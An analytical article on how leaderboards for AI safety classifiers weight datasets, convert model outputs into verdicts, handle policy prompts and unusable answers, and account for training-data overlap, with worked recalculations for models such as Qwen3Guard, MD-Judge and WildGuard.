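GuardRate's formula takes the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe items caught and the share of safe items passed. Unlike F1, it doesn't use precision, so it doesn't depend on the proportion of unsafe items in the dataset. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's F1 fell from 0.853 on garbled requests to 0.756 on AI responses, but its score with GuardRate's formula rises from 0.870 to 0.900. A program that flags everything scores zero because it passes no safe items. The formula can't penalize such a program on datasets that contain only unsafe items, because they have no false-positive rate. HiveTrace calculates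 only recall for those datasets.

HiveTrace then takes the harmonic mean of the dataset scores within each group, such as the jailbreak tests, and the geometric mean across groups:

group score = N / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s_N)

final score = (g₁ × g₂ × … × g_M)^(1/M)

Here N is the number of datasets in the group, M is the number of groups, and the g's are the group scores. The harmonic mean within each group is meant to stop easy test sets from hiding a poor result on the same topic. HiveTrace explains the geometric mean across groups by saying that it "penalizes imbalance more strongly". It does penalize imbalance more than an arithmetic mean, but less than the harmonic mean, which is always the lowest of the three when scores are unequal. With 18 groups at 0.90 and one at 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.858, the geometric mean 0.802 and the harmonic mean 0.633.

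Grouping also helps because ten jailbreak datasets together get no more weight than a group with one dataset. But it leaves HiveTrace to decide what counts as a group.

Rules that heavily penalize low scores also heavily penalize classifiers for testing errors. Using the wrong input format or misreading a classifier's answers can give a decent classifier a recall near zero, as probably happened to MDJudge 1. An equal-weight average over many datasets would greatly reduce the effect of one such score, but under GuardRate's formulas, a single zero makes both the group score and the final score zero.

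White Circle's CircleGuardBench also multiplies a classifier's F1 scores, but then lowers the result for errors during the test run and for slowness. The speed factor falls to 0.7 as the running time approaches the slowest acceptable time, so a slow classifier can score at most 0.7. White Circle says a fast model with 0.95 accuracy can therefore beat a slower one that makes no mistakes. Speed matters in a live chat, but for a team that checks old logs overnight, the speed penalty makes the ranking worse, and the team can't undo it without the accuracy scores.

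### One table of results, three winners

Another approach is to use only the order of the scores. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes the mean rank, which ranks the classifiers on each dataset and then averages each classifier's ranks. The classifier with the lowest mean rank wins. This avoids the problem that F1 scores from different datasets are not on the same scale, but a lead of 0.1 points counts the same as a lead of 30.

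The table below combines Harsh and colleagues' recall figures for each dataset in three ways. The pooled recall is theirs, and the other two totals are calculated from their results. The table shows the six classifiers with the highest pooled recall, but ranks them among all 14. Tied classifiers share the average of their places.

| Classifier | RealToxicity-Prompts | HarmBench | Strong-REJECT | BeaverTails | Pooled recall | Equal-weight average | Mean rank |
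|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.801 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 0.948 | 0.840 (1st) | 0.824 (6th) | 3.63 (3rd) |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.730 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.773 (2nd) | 0.901 (1st) | 3.25 (2nd) |
| WildGuard | 0.666 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.738 (3rd) | 0.899 (2nd) | 2.88 (1st) |
| MD-Judge | 0.622 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.709 (4th) | 0.889 (3rd) | 3.75 (4th) |
| Granite Guardian | 0.624 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.688 (5th) | 0.868 (4th) | 4.25 (5th) |
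| DynaGuard | 0.594 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.666 (6th) | 0.857 (5th) | 6.00 (6th) |

For Qwen3Guard, the equal-weight average is (0.8011 + 1.0000 + 0.5455 + 0.9477) / 4 = 0.824. For Nemotron Safety, it is (0.7303 + 0.9903 + 1.0000 + 0.8828) / 4 = 0.901.

Qwen3Guard falls from first place in the pooled score to sixth with equal weights because of StrongREJECT. The classifier caught 84 of the dataset's 154 harmful requests, while the other five in the table caught them all. The 70 misses lower its pooled recall by only 0.0016 because the pool contains 43,393 unsafe items. With equal weights, StrongREJECT makes up a quarter of the total, and one of its items counts as much as 205 unsafe items from RealToxicityPrompts.

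Qwen3Guard would need only 48 more catches to return to first place. By the formula in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, a classifier that wants to lead an equal-weight average over m datasets must gain a total of m times the gap between its average and the leader's. For Qwen3Guard, that total is 4 × 0.077 = 0.31. It could gain up to 0.45 on StrongREJECT alone, so a developer would only have to train for that one small dataset to take first place.

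Qwen3Guard's result on StrongREJECT is also odd. The classifier caught all 103 of the similar requests in HarmBench, and even the weaker GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B caught 83% of StrongREJECT. Harsh and colleagues suggest a bias specific to the dataset, but a fault in the test run seems at least as likely. In that case, equal weighting let a technical fault lower Qwen3Guard's rank by five places.

### Why neither weighting is neutral

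Harsh and colleagues checked whether the mix of datasets drives their ranking by comparing RealToxicityPrompts with the other three datasets. They concluded that the rankings are consistent and robust to dataset composition, particularly for the top seven classifiers built on language models. Results on the two large datasets give this some support, since Qwen3Guard leads on both, and DynaGuard and DuoGuard are the last two of the seven on both.

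But the order in between is less stable. Nemotron Safety ranks second of the seven on RealToxicityPrompts and fourth on BeaverTails, while MD-Judge ranks fifth on RealToxicityPrompts and second on BeaverTails. Qwen3Guard ranks last on StrongREJECT. A comparison that pools the three smaller datasets can't show these differences, because BeaverTails makes up 98% of the combined items (11,553 of 11,810).

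The claim fails outside the top seven. EthicalEye, a small toxicity detector, ranks third of 14 on RealToxicityPrompts but 13th on BeaverTails. It drops from eighth on pooled recall to 13th with equal weights. Across all 14 classifiers, the squared rank differences between the pooled and equal-weight rankings add up to 86, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 86) / (14 × 195) = 0.81. The two rankings are clearly related, but a reader choosing which classifier to install would reach a different conclusion from each.

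The pooled ranking treats every item equally, so larger datasets count for more, and a dataset's size mostly reflects how easy it was to make. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the unsafe items because it was labelled by software, which made it easy to build at that size. Harsh and colleagues had already removed 31,921 of its items because flirtation didn't fit their categories. Keeping them would have changed the weights for reasons unrelated to how much anyone cares about toxic sentence fragments. Pooled recall is the right measure for someone whose traffic has the same mix as the pool, but it is hard to think of a product whose traffic does.

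Equal weights depend on how the items are split into datasets, which is just as arbitrary. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are both short lists of harmful requests, but because they are separate datasets, their 257 items get half of the total weight. Qwen3Guard caught 187 of these items. If Harsh and colleagues had merged the two datasets, its average over the resulting three datasets would be (0.801 + 0.728 + 0.948) / 3 = 0.825. Without any change in the classifiers' answers, that would lift it from sixth place to a tie for fourth with Granite Guardian.

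The order of two classifiers by mean rank can also depend on which others are in the comparison, even ones that aren't contending for first place. Qwen3Guard comes 11th on StrongREJECT, partly because GuardReasoner, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B all did better there. Those four rank 10th to 13th on pooled recall, and Qwen3Guard also beats all of them on the equal-weight average. Removing them moves Qwen3Guard from 11th to seventh on StrongREJECT and makes its mean rank (1 + 1.5 + 7 + 1) / 4 = 2.63. WildGuard's mean rank stays at 2.88, so Qwen3Guard moves ahead of it into first place.

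Arrow's theorem, a decades-old result in voting theory, shows that with at least three candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet a few modest conditions at once. One of them is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reviews attempts to apply such results to AI benchmarks, including work in which Zhang and Hardt found a trade-off between diversity and stability. *Vote'n'Rank* lets users choose among eight voting-style rules according to their preferences, which at least makes the choice explicit.

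### A leaderboard with five copies of its prompts

The public GuardBench leaderboard pools the items within each of six columns, calculates an F1 score for each column, and averages the six scores with equal weight. The latest available copy, dated 18 October 2025, lists 15 models.

Including the four translated columns moves MD-Judge from fifth place to eleventh. It scores 86.11 on English prompts and 85.87 on English responses, but 68.28 in German, 67.18 in French, 66.44 in Italian and 72.06 in Spanish. Its average is 86.0 over the two English columns and 74.3 over all six.

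| Model | All six columns | English columns only |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 86.4 (1st) | 88.2 (1st) |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 85.5 (2nd) | 87.3 (2nd) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 84.8 (3rd) | 86.8 (3rd) |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 84.3 (4th) | 86.4 (4th) |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 82.2 (5th) | 81.9 (8th) |
| MD-Judge | 74.3 (11th) | 86.0 (5th) |

IBM's first four places survive the change. Its lead over the best competitor doesn't hold up as well, and shrinks from 4.2 points over Llama Guard Defensive to 2.2 points over MD-Judge. An English-only developer looking at the full average would probably never have considered MD-Judge, even though it is only 0.4 points behind the fourth-placed Granite Guardian on the columns that matter. (Its training on BeaverTails may flatter it here.)

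According to the leaderboard, the response column covers more than 33,000 single-turn conversations, each with one message and one answer. In the list that Bassani and Sanchez published, only BeaverTails (11,088) and UnsafeQA (22,180) fit that description, and their sizes add up to 33,268. The six datasets of longer conversations therefore seem to have no weight, although IBM Research described the scores as covering all 40 datasets.

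*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes a general method for weighting benchmarks that contain repeated tests. The benchmark's designer chooses how to measure the similarity between tasks, and a formula then makes similar tasks share their weight. Every task keeps some weight. Adding a near-copy of a task takes weight from that task and its close neighbours but leaves unrelated tasks almost unaffected, so a benchmark can grow without giving extra weight to tasks that are easy to duplicate.

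The simplest version of the idea would give the five prompt columns together half of the total weight and the responses the other half. MD-Judge averages 72.0 on the prompt columns and scores 85.9 on responses, so its total would be (72.0 + 85.9) / 2 = 78.9, and it would rank ninth. IBM's lead over the best competitor would grow to 5.5 points.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the designer to choose a measure of similarity, which is the hard part here. The German prompts have nearly the same content as the English ones, but they test different language skills. The full average may well be the better guide for a company with customers in Munich and Milan.

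### The weight a dataset really has

The stated weights don't settle how much each dataset influences a ranking. Take two classifiers with dataset scores a₁ to aₖ and b₁ to bₖ, and let w₁ to wₖ be the weights. The difference between their totals is

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ).

If two classifiers score the same on a dataset, that dataset adds nothing to the difference between their combined scores, however large its weight. If every classifier scores the same on it, the dataset raises or lowers all the combined scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking.

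For a whole field of classifiers, the corresponding measure is the effective weight, which Stanley and Wang introduced in 1968 for psychological tests. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the definition. Let x be the classifiers' scores on one dataset, w that dataset's nominal weight and y the total. Then

effective weight = covariance of wx and y / variance of y = w × (spread of x / spread of y) × correlation of x and y,

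where spread means the standard deviation across classifiers. The effective weights of all the datasets add up to 1. For a given nominal weight and correlation, a dataset on which the scores are twice as spread out has twice the influence.

Paruolo and colleagues, writing about country indices and university league tables, give the example of a dean who rates staff by the plain average of their scores for publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three scores are uncorrelated and publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total (7/9) and the others for 11% each (1/9). Giving all three the same variance doesn't fully equalise their influence. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each is then more strongly correlated with the total than publications are. *Purely analytic composites*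 (2026) likewise notes that in any plain sum of standardised indicators, those that correlate with the others count for more.

GuardBench's four translations correlate with one another, and together they account for 70% of the variation in total scores, slightly more than their nominal weight of two thirds. Calculated from the October 2025 table, their effective weights, meaning their individual shares of that variation, are 17% for German, 18% for French, 19% for Italian and 16% for Spanish. The English prompts have a nominal weight of 17% but an effective weight of only 12%, because the models' F1 scores are closer together in English, where they range over 13 points, compared with 19 in Italian.

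The effect is much larger in the results from Harsh and colleagues. The table gives each dataset's share of the unsafe items, which is its weight in pooled recall, alongside its nominal and effective weights in the equal-weight average. The effective weights are recalculated from Harsh and colleagues' recall figures, once for all 14 classifiers and once for the six with the highest pooled recall.

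| Dataset | Share of unsafe items | Nominal weight | Effective weight, all 14 | Effective weight, top six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 72.8% | 25% | 10% | −24% |
| HarmBench | 0.2% | 25% | 35% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.4% | 25% | 29% | 126% |
| BeaverTails | 26.6% | 25% | 26% | −2% |

HarmBench has the most influence on the full ranking, because the toxicity detectors catch almost nothing there and the larger models catch nearly everything. It has almost no influence among the top six models, which all score at least 0.98 on it, and their order stays the same if it is left out of the average. Removing StrongREJECT instead returns all six to their pooled order, with Qwen3Guard first.

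Some effective weights are negative because good scores on a dataset can go together with low totals. Qwen3Guard, for example, has the best score of the six classifiers on RealToxicityPrompts but the lowest total. Paruolo and colleagues point out that effective weights therefore can't be read as shares of the variance, and they prefer a related measure that is never negative. HarmBench and StrongREJECT have the same nominal weight and similar contents, but one decides the order at the top and the other has almost no effect on it, whichever measure one uses.

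*The Benchmark Lottery* notes that averaging scores with a fixed maximum gives extra, unintended influence to tasks on which models still have a lot of room to improve. For safety classifiers this may be partly desirable, since a hard dataset tells strong classifiers apart better than an easy one. But scores can also spread out because of wrong labels, an unusual policy or a badly chosen input format, and averaging then gives those faults extra influence.

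Dividing each dataset's scores by their spread before averaging is one way to try to give every dataset the same influence, but it would exaggerate small differences on HarmBench. The top six differ there by at most two requests out of 103, so each of those requests would have a very large effect on the average. Adjusting the weights instead often doesn't work either. Paruolo and colleagues examined six well-known indices and found that in most cases, because the indicators were correlated, no set of non-negative weights could give them their intended importance.

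## How different outputs and policy prompts are made comparable

Because classifiers produce outputs in different formats, every leaderboard needs rules for converting those outputs into "safe" or "unsafe". Harsh and colleagues published a rule for each of their 14 classifiers, and the table shows five of these rules.

| Classifier | What it returns | Counts as unsafe if |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Yes or no to "harmful request", among other fields | "Harmful request" is yes |
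| ShieldGemma | Yes or no to "does this violate the policy?" | The answer is yes |
| DuoGuard | 12 probabilities, one per risk category | Any probability exceeds 0.5 |
| PoliteGuard | Polite, somewhat polite, neutral or impolite | The label is "impolite" |
| Qwen3Guard | Safe, controversial or unsafe | The label is "controversial" or "unsafe" |

DuoGuard flags a prompt if any of its twelve category scores passes 0.5, so a safe prompt has twelve chances to cause a false alarm. If each category had an independent 1% chance of passing 0.5 on a safe prompt, the classifier would flag 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, of safe prompts. Real category scores tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure would be lower, but a longer list of categories still means more false alarms at the same cut-off.

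ShieldGemma's yes or no comes from a finer measurement. Mozilla.ai's library page for *ShieldGemma* describes how the software reads the model's raw scores for the words "Yes" and "No", here y and n, and converts them into a probability of violation:

probability = eʸ / (eʸ + eⁿ).

According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card* for the image version, the ShieldGemma models are designed to be used with a probability score. Harsh and colleagues used the generated word instead. That normally gives the same verdict as a cut-off of 0.5 on the score, but it doesn't test the other cut-offs a deployer could choose.

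WildGuard judges the request and the response separately, so a tester also has to pick the right field. Artificial Analysis scored only the request field, which is correct for a test of prompts. According to its *WildGuard* page, Mozilla.ai's library rejects an exchange if either the request or the response is harmful. That rule is sensible in a product but would distort a test of responses. WildGuardTest has 754 harmful prompts and 284 harmful responses, so at least about 450 of its harmful prompts have safe answers. Under the library's rule, even a perfect classifier would get all of those wrong, and its F1 could be at most 568 / (568 + 450) = 0.56.

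### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Of the output conversions in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's matters most. They counted its "controversial" label as unsafe, and also published results with it counted as safe. The precision ranks, F1 ranks and false-positive rates below are recalculated from their figures.

| | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
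|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.0% (1st of 14) | 46.8% (10th) |
| Precision | 68.8% (11th) | 89.1% (1st) |
| F1 | 75.6% (2nd) | 61.3% (8th) |
| False-positive rate | 46% | 7% |

Harsh and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a production system must either block or allow a message, and that missing harmful content is worse than a false alarm. But flagging 46% of safe items is a serious drawback, even if some of the labels are doubtful because they depend on text the classifiers never saw.

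We can also calculate from the published figures how often Qwen3Guard used the "controversial" label. When the label counts as unsafe, the model caught 36,437 of the 43,393 unsafe items (a recall of 0.8397) and flagged about 52,970 items (36,437 divided by its precision of 0.6879). When the label counts as safe, it caught 20,286 and flagged about 22,760. The model therefore labelled about 30,200 items controversial, 38% of the benchmark, and about 16,150 of those (53%) were unsafe. Either way of counting the label misclassifies roughly half of these items.

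The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen Team trained some models to lean towards "safe" and others towards "unsafe", then labelled the training items on which they disagreed as controversial. Users can count controversial cases as safe (loose mode) or unsafe (strict mode), depending on the application. The better choice also varies by dataset. On ToxicChat, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode, while on Aegis it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode.

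Artificial Analysis includes Qwen3Guard and gives ToxicChat a third of the total weight, but doesn't say whether it counted the "controversial" label as safe or unsafe. If that choice changed Qwen3Guard's ToxicChat score by the same 13.9 points in its comparison, it would change the model's average by 13.9 / 3 = 4.6 points through that dataset alone.

Other comparisons differ on whether Qwen3Guard performs better in strict or loose mode. On requests in Reflection's own test, Ovalle and colleagues report an F1 of 78.4% in strict mode, which ranks fifth among eight models, and 64.0% in loose mode, which ranks last. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), loose mode scores 87.1 and strict mode 78.9. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival classifier, tests Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, although its developers tuned PGuard's cut-offs on held-out data.

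Listing the two modes in separate rows, as *YuFeng-XGuard* does, is the best solution. Ovalle and colleagues do this in their detailed results but plot the average of the two modes in their main chart. On requests, that average is (78.4 + 64.0) / 2 = 71.2%, a score that neither mode achieves.

### Comparing classifiers at the same false-positive rate

Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes come from the same model, but their F1 scores differ by 14 points. Most of the gap reflects how readily each mode flags a request, since strict mode flags 29.3% of safe requests and loose mode flags 5.9%.

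Ovalle and colleagues also compared the models in a way that largely removes this difference. They scored each item from the probabilities a model assigned to its possible verdicts. For Qwen3Guard's strict mode, the score was the combined probability of "controversial" and "unsafe", and for loose mode it was the probability of "unsafe" alone. They then set each model's cut-off as low as possible without flagging more than 5% of safe items. At that limit, strict mode catches 43.2% of harmful requests and loose mode 47.1%, so the gap is much smaller and loose mode is now ahead.

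This method makes the choice of label conversion matter much less, but the choice of limit can matter a lot. When classifiers may flag at most 5% of safe requests, Reflection's Iris Content Guard catches 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, catches only 46.6%. At a 10% limit, they catch 88.6% and 87.3%. DeepSeek's normal verdicts flag 8.6% of safe requests, so it has to flag fewer requests to meet the 5% limit. Like other models that reason before answering, it gives nearly every item a probability close to 0 or 1, so a small change in the cut-off can discard many correct flags. Reflection trained Iris to produce graded scores instead. The 5% limit is realistic for a team with few reviewers, but it also suits Reflection's product particularly well.

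### When a classifier gives no usable answer

Sometimes a classifier returns an answer that software can't convert into a verdict. Harsh and colleagues excluded these answers from their calculations, while Ovalle and colleagues counted them as wrong, whether the item was safe or harmful.

Leaving out unusable answers probably raised GuardReasoner's reported recall in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues. Its recall of 51.1% means that it missed 48.9% of unsafe items, but another table in the paper gives 39.0%. Both figures can be correct if the first covers only usable answers and the second covers all unsafe items. In that case, 0.390 / 0.489 = 80% of the answers were usable, and recall over all unsafe items was 0.80 × 0.511 = 41%. GuardReasoner would then fall from tenth place to eleventh, behind ShieldGemma.

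Five answers also seem to be missing from its recall on HarmBench. The published value, 0.9898, can't come from all 103 items, but it matches 97/98. The prompt may be the cause, because Harsh and colleagues asked this reasoning classifier for a one-word answer.

Counting unusable answers as wrong is the safer rule for a leaderboard, because otherwise a classifier can raise its score by giving unusable answers to hard items. The rule is a little harsher than real use, because a product that blocks a message whenever the check fails would at least stop the harmful ones. A well-designed prompt can almost eliminate unusable answers. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) could read all but 2 of 8,388 answers from six general-purpose models.

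### How much the policy text matters

Bassani and Sanchez tested the effect of policy wording with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. They ran it on GuardBench twice, once with Mistral's recommended moderation prompt and once with MD-Judge's policy text. MD-Judge was trained from another version of Mistral 7B on safety data, so the experiment shows how much of MD-Judge's advantage a better prompt could provide without that training.

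On ToxicChat, the new policy raised Mistral's F1 from 0.415 to 0.671. Scores went up on 36 of the 40 datasets, and Mistral beat MD-Judge on 20 of them, including all four translated sets. MD-Judge stayed well ahead on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, two of its training sources.

Bassani and Sanchez note that the two policies overlap a lot in meaning but differ in wording and structure. The new policy didn't improve results everywhere; Mistral's recall fell from 0.810 to 0.574 on a set of questions taken from jailbreak prompts. It's unclear whether the policy made Mistral better at telling safe from unsafe or only changed how readily it flags, because F1 and recall don't distinguish between these effects. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that prompts shifted chat models' cut-offs more than their ability to tell cases apart, which suggests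 that the second effect can be large.

Prompt changes that preserve the meaning can still affect results. Hu asked general-purpose models to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to let it pass, then swapped the letters. In 4 of 12 model-dataset combinations, the swap reversed whether false alarms or misses were more common. Rewording the policy did so in only one.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes a similar problem with a language model that judges whether other models' answers are harmful, a task close to that of an output guard. Across twelve versions of the judge's prompt, the share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. For the six models tested, the total range averaged 13.4 points, and surface rewording alone moved the share by an average of 10.8 points.

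### Each model's own prompt or one policy for all

Artificial Analysis ran each classifier the way its developer documents, which resulted in four groups:

- Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard, NVIDIA's newer classifiers and OpenAI's moderation service received only the test prompt, in their built-in format.
- WildGuard and two older NVIDIA classifiers received the prompt template that their developers publish.
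- GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma received a policy that Artificial Analysis had written.
- Two general-purpose OpenAI models received a short instruction to act as a classifier. Artificial Analysis calls their results exploratory.

The classifiers therefore applied different rules to the same prompts. The GPT-OSS-Safeguard policy gives a request for a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of a safe prompt. One of the NVIDIA templates lists 23 harm categories, including "Sexual", "Profanity" and "Unauthorized Advice", and makes no exception for such requests. Both classifiers could follow their instructions perfectly and still disagree, and one of them would then be wrong according to the dataset's label.

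Even the three classifiers that take a policy received different texts. Only Granite Guardian's mentions jailbreak attempts. ShieldGemma's is a single "No Dangerous Content" guideline that also covers fraud, privacy abuse and cyber abuse, which are outside the four categories that Google advertises. Artificial Analysis says this makes ShieldGemma's task "broader, not easier". The guideline also leaves out sexual content, one of the four. ShieldGemma's score is therefore a poor measure of how well it does the job Google designed it for.

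Keeping to the original categories also has a drawback. In Hu's comparison, ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items, and most of the harms in BeaverTails, because its policy covers so few types of harm. That result is useful to someone who plans to use ShieldGemma unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the model could detect the other harms if its policy included them.

Giving every classifier the same policy would remove these differences, but some classifiers can't accept one, which is why Ovalle and colleagues left Qwen3Guard out of their comparison on public datasets. Others accept a policy but may handle a long one badly. FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models, advises Shieldstral users to send a separate query for each policy. Ovalle and colleagues gave Shieldstral a policy with 14 categories and seem to have asked for a single verdict. A shared policy also favours whoever wrote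 it, and Reflection had trained Iris on the shared policy it used.

Running each model as documented is the better default for a public leaderboard, since most people who download a model will run it that way. A shared policy is more informative for developers who plan to write their own rules, but only for comparing classifiers built to accept such rules. Artificial Analysis puts both kinds of result in one ranking, which is hardest to justify for models whose policy the tester had to invent. A second row for each of these models, scored under a different policy, would at least show how much their scores depend on the policy.

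### Mozilla's rule for comparable scores

According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library records the dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and harness (the testing software) for each score in its registry. It automatically restricts each ranked column to scores that match on all five.

Under this rule, the registry separates scores on ToxicChat's November 2023 release from scores on its January 2024 release. It also separates F1 at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 from "optimal F1", which uses the cut-off that gives the best result. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose scores would go in separate columns because their label mappings differ. The registry shows a missing score as a dash, not a zero, so a test that nobody ran doesn't count against a classifier.

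But the record has no field for the policy text. The two Mistral runs on ToxicChat, with F1 scores of 0.415 and 0.671, could match on all five points unless someone noted the policy in another field. The harness field can also be too vague. In the documentation's example, a score copied from a developer's model card has the harness "published:model-card". Scores from two developers who used different testing software could both get that entry, and the registry would then treat them as comparable.

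## Training data that overlaps with the test sets

Two scores that match on all five of Mozilla.ai's points can still not be comparable if one developer trained its classifier on data from the same source as the test. The registry has a separate warning field for this problem, which is called training overlap. It ranges from test items that end up in the training data to a classifier that has only learned how a dataset's annotators tend to label items.

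### Copies, training splits and labelling rules

In the plainest case, the training data contains a copy of a test item and its label, so the classifier can get that item right from memory. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this direct contamination and include translated and reworded copies. They ask whether keeping the test set private would have prevented the exposure. Reworded copies are hard to find but can still raise scores. Angulo and colleagues cite a study in which training on reworded test items lifted a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4.

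Developers also train on a dataset's official training split. WildGuardMix, for example, is split into WildGuardTrain and WildGuardTest. Training on the first can improve a classifier's score on the second even if they share no items, because both come from the same project and follow the same labelling rules. The classifier learns features common to both, such as the style of the prompts and how the annotators label borderline cases.

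A classifier can learn a dataset's labelling rules without training on any of its texts. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong et al., 2024) trained a small classifier partly on 100,000 harmful instructions that a language model had generated and Llama Guard 3 had labelled. Those labels could pass on whatever Llama Guard 3 had learned from its own training data.

Deduplication compares the training texts with the test texts and deletes the matches. It removes exact copies, and reworded ones if the matching is good enough. It doesn't remove the advantage of using the training split, because those texts already differ from the test texts. It also doesn't remove labelling rules learned from related data. Angulo and colleagues would class both as distributional contamination, in which the test items are new but follow a pattern seen in training.

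Their taxonomy also includes derivative contamination, where the training data contains the material used to write the test items. GuardBench's UnsafeQA could have this problem, since Bassani and Sanchez built it from published prompts. The other two types involve questions whose answers became known later and systems that find the answers during the test. They matter little for a classifier that only reads a message and labels it.

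### What a training split is worth

In their results table, Bassani and Sanchez star a score if the model was trained on that dataset's training set. Only three scores have a star: Toxic Chat T5 and MD-Judge on ToxicChat, and MD-Judge on BeaverTails. Toxic Chat T5 is about a tenth the size of MD-Judge, and ToxicChat is the only safety dataset listed for it.

| Model | Trained on ToxicChat | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest | Combined English prompts |
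|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Chat T5 | Yes | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.632 | 0.583 |
| MD-Judge | Yes | 0.816 | 0.774 | 0.858 | 0.861 |
| Llama Guard Permissive | No | 0.678 | 0.756 | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | No | 0.577 | 0.658 | 0.783 | 0.850 |

Toxic Chat T5 has the highest F1 on ToxicChat, but it ranks eighth of twelve models on the combined English prompts and scores only 0.448 on BeaverTails. A leaderboard that used only ToxicChat would have ranked one of the paper's weaker models first.

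MD-Judge allows a better estimate of how much the training helps, because Bassani and Sanchez gave the same policy text to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a close relative without the safety training. MD-Judge scores 14.5 points higher than Mistral-7B-Instruct on ToxicChat and 14.7 points higher on BeaverTails. On the other 15 English datasets that contain both safe and unsafe items, it scores only 0.9 points higher on average. The individual results range from 24.9 points higher to 21.5 points lower, so the average is only a rough guide. Even so, most of the reliable benefit seems to be on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, the two datasets in the benchmark whose training sets MD-Judge's developers used.

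Bassani and Sanchez name MD-Judge the best model for conversations. Its lead over Llama Guard Defensive, recalculated here from their F1 scores on the eight English conversation datasets, depends partly on BeaverTails:

- With BeaverTails: 5.378 / 8 = 0.672 for MD-Judge and 5.171 / 8 = 0.646 for Llama Guard Defensive, a lead of 2.6 points.
- Without BeaverTails: 4.491 / 7 = 0.642 and 4.393 / 7 = 0.628, a lead of 1.4 points.

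MD-Judge still scores higher overall, but almost half of its lead comes from one dataset. Llama Guard Defensive beats it on HarmfulQA and ProsocialDialog, two of the three largest conversation datasets. The effect could be larger on the public GuardBench leaderboard, because BeaverTails appears to supply a third of the items in the response column and UnsafeQA the rest. MD-Judge leads Llama Guard Defensive by 10.9 points on BeaverTails and by 5.0 on UnsafeQA.

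Lee and colleagues' results show a similar pattern for WildGuardMix. As a baseline, they trained a 435-million-parameter model on the dataset's training split, without the invented instructions. It trails the much larger WildGuard by 1.8 points on OpenAI Moderation, 4.3 on ToxicChat and 2.2 on HarmBench, but the two are nearly equal on the WildGuardMix test split, at 0.751 and 0.750. All five classifiers in the comparison that were trained on WildGuardMix score at least 0.728 on that split, while the others score at most 0.687.

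A big lead isn't always a sign of overlap, though. The same baseline beats Llama Guard 3 by 12.6 points on ToxicChat, which isn't in the training data that Lee and colleagues describe.

Overlap matters more when a leaderboard has few datasets. Artificial Analysis averages three, and two of them, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, have public training splits. If training on ToxicChat raised a classifier's ToxicChat score by 14.5 points on this leaderboard too, its average would rise by 14.5 / 3 = 4.8 points.

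### Which classifiers overlap with which tests

Stars and warnings are only useful if they are complete. Bassani and Sanchez describe two of the models they test as fine-tuned on ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about groups, but those models' ToxiGen scores of 0.793 and 0.741 have no star.

Mozilla.ai's registry has similar gaps. Its *WildGuard* page gives an F1 of 0.956 on WildGuardMix, with a contamination warning. Its *HarmAug-Guard* page gives 0.958 without a warning, although Lee and colleagues say they trained that classifier on WildGuardMix's training split. The pages for *Qwen3Guard* and *PolyGuard* give 0.969 and 0.966, also without a warning, and neither lists the training data. The registry's scores come from a different test setup and aren't comparable with those in the HarmAug paper. A reader who relied on the warnings would discount WildGuard, which already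 has the lowest score of the four, and trust HarmAug-Guard, which has the same overlap.

The table below shows whether each classifier's training data overlaps with each test dataset, based on the source in the last column. "Known" means that the training data includes items from the same dataset or overlaps with it. "Not listed" means that the source describes the training data without mentioning the dataset. This doesn't rule out overlap, because datasets often include items from other datasets. "Unknown" means that the source leaves the overlap unclear, though other documentation might clarify it. The Aegis column covers both versions of that dataset.

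| Classifier | WildGuardTest | Aegis | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Known | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | *WildGuard* |
| HarmAug-Guard | Known | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Lee and colleagues |
| MD-Judge | Not listed | Not listed | Known | Known | Bassani and Sanchez |
| Toxic Chat T5 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Known | Bassani and Sanchez |
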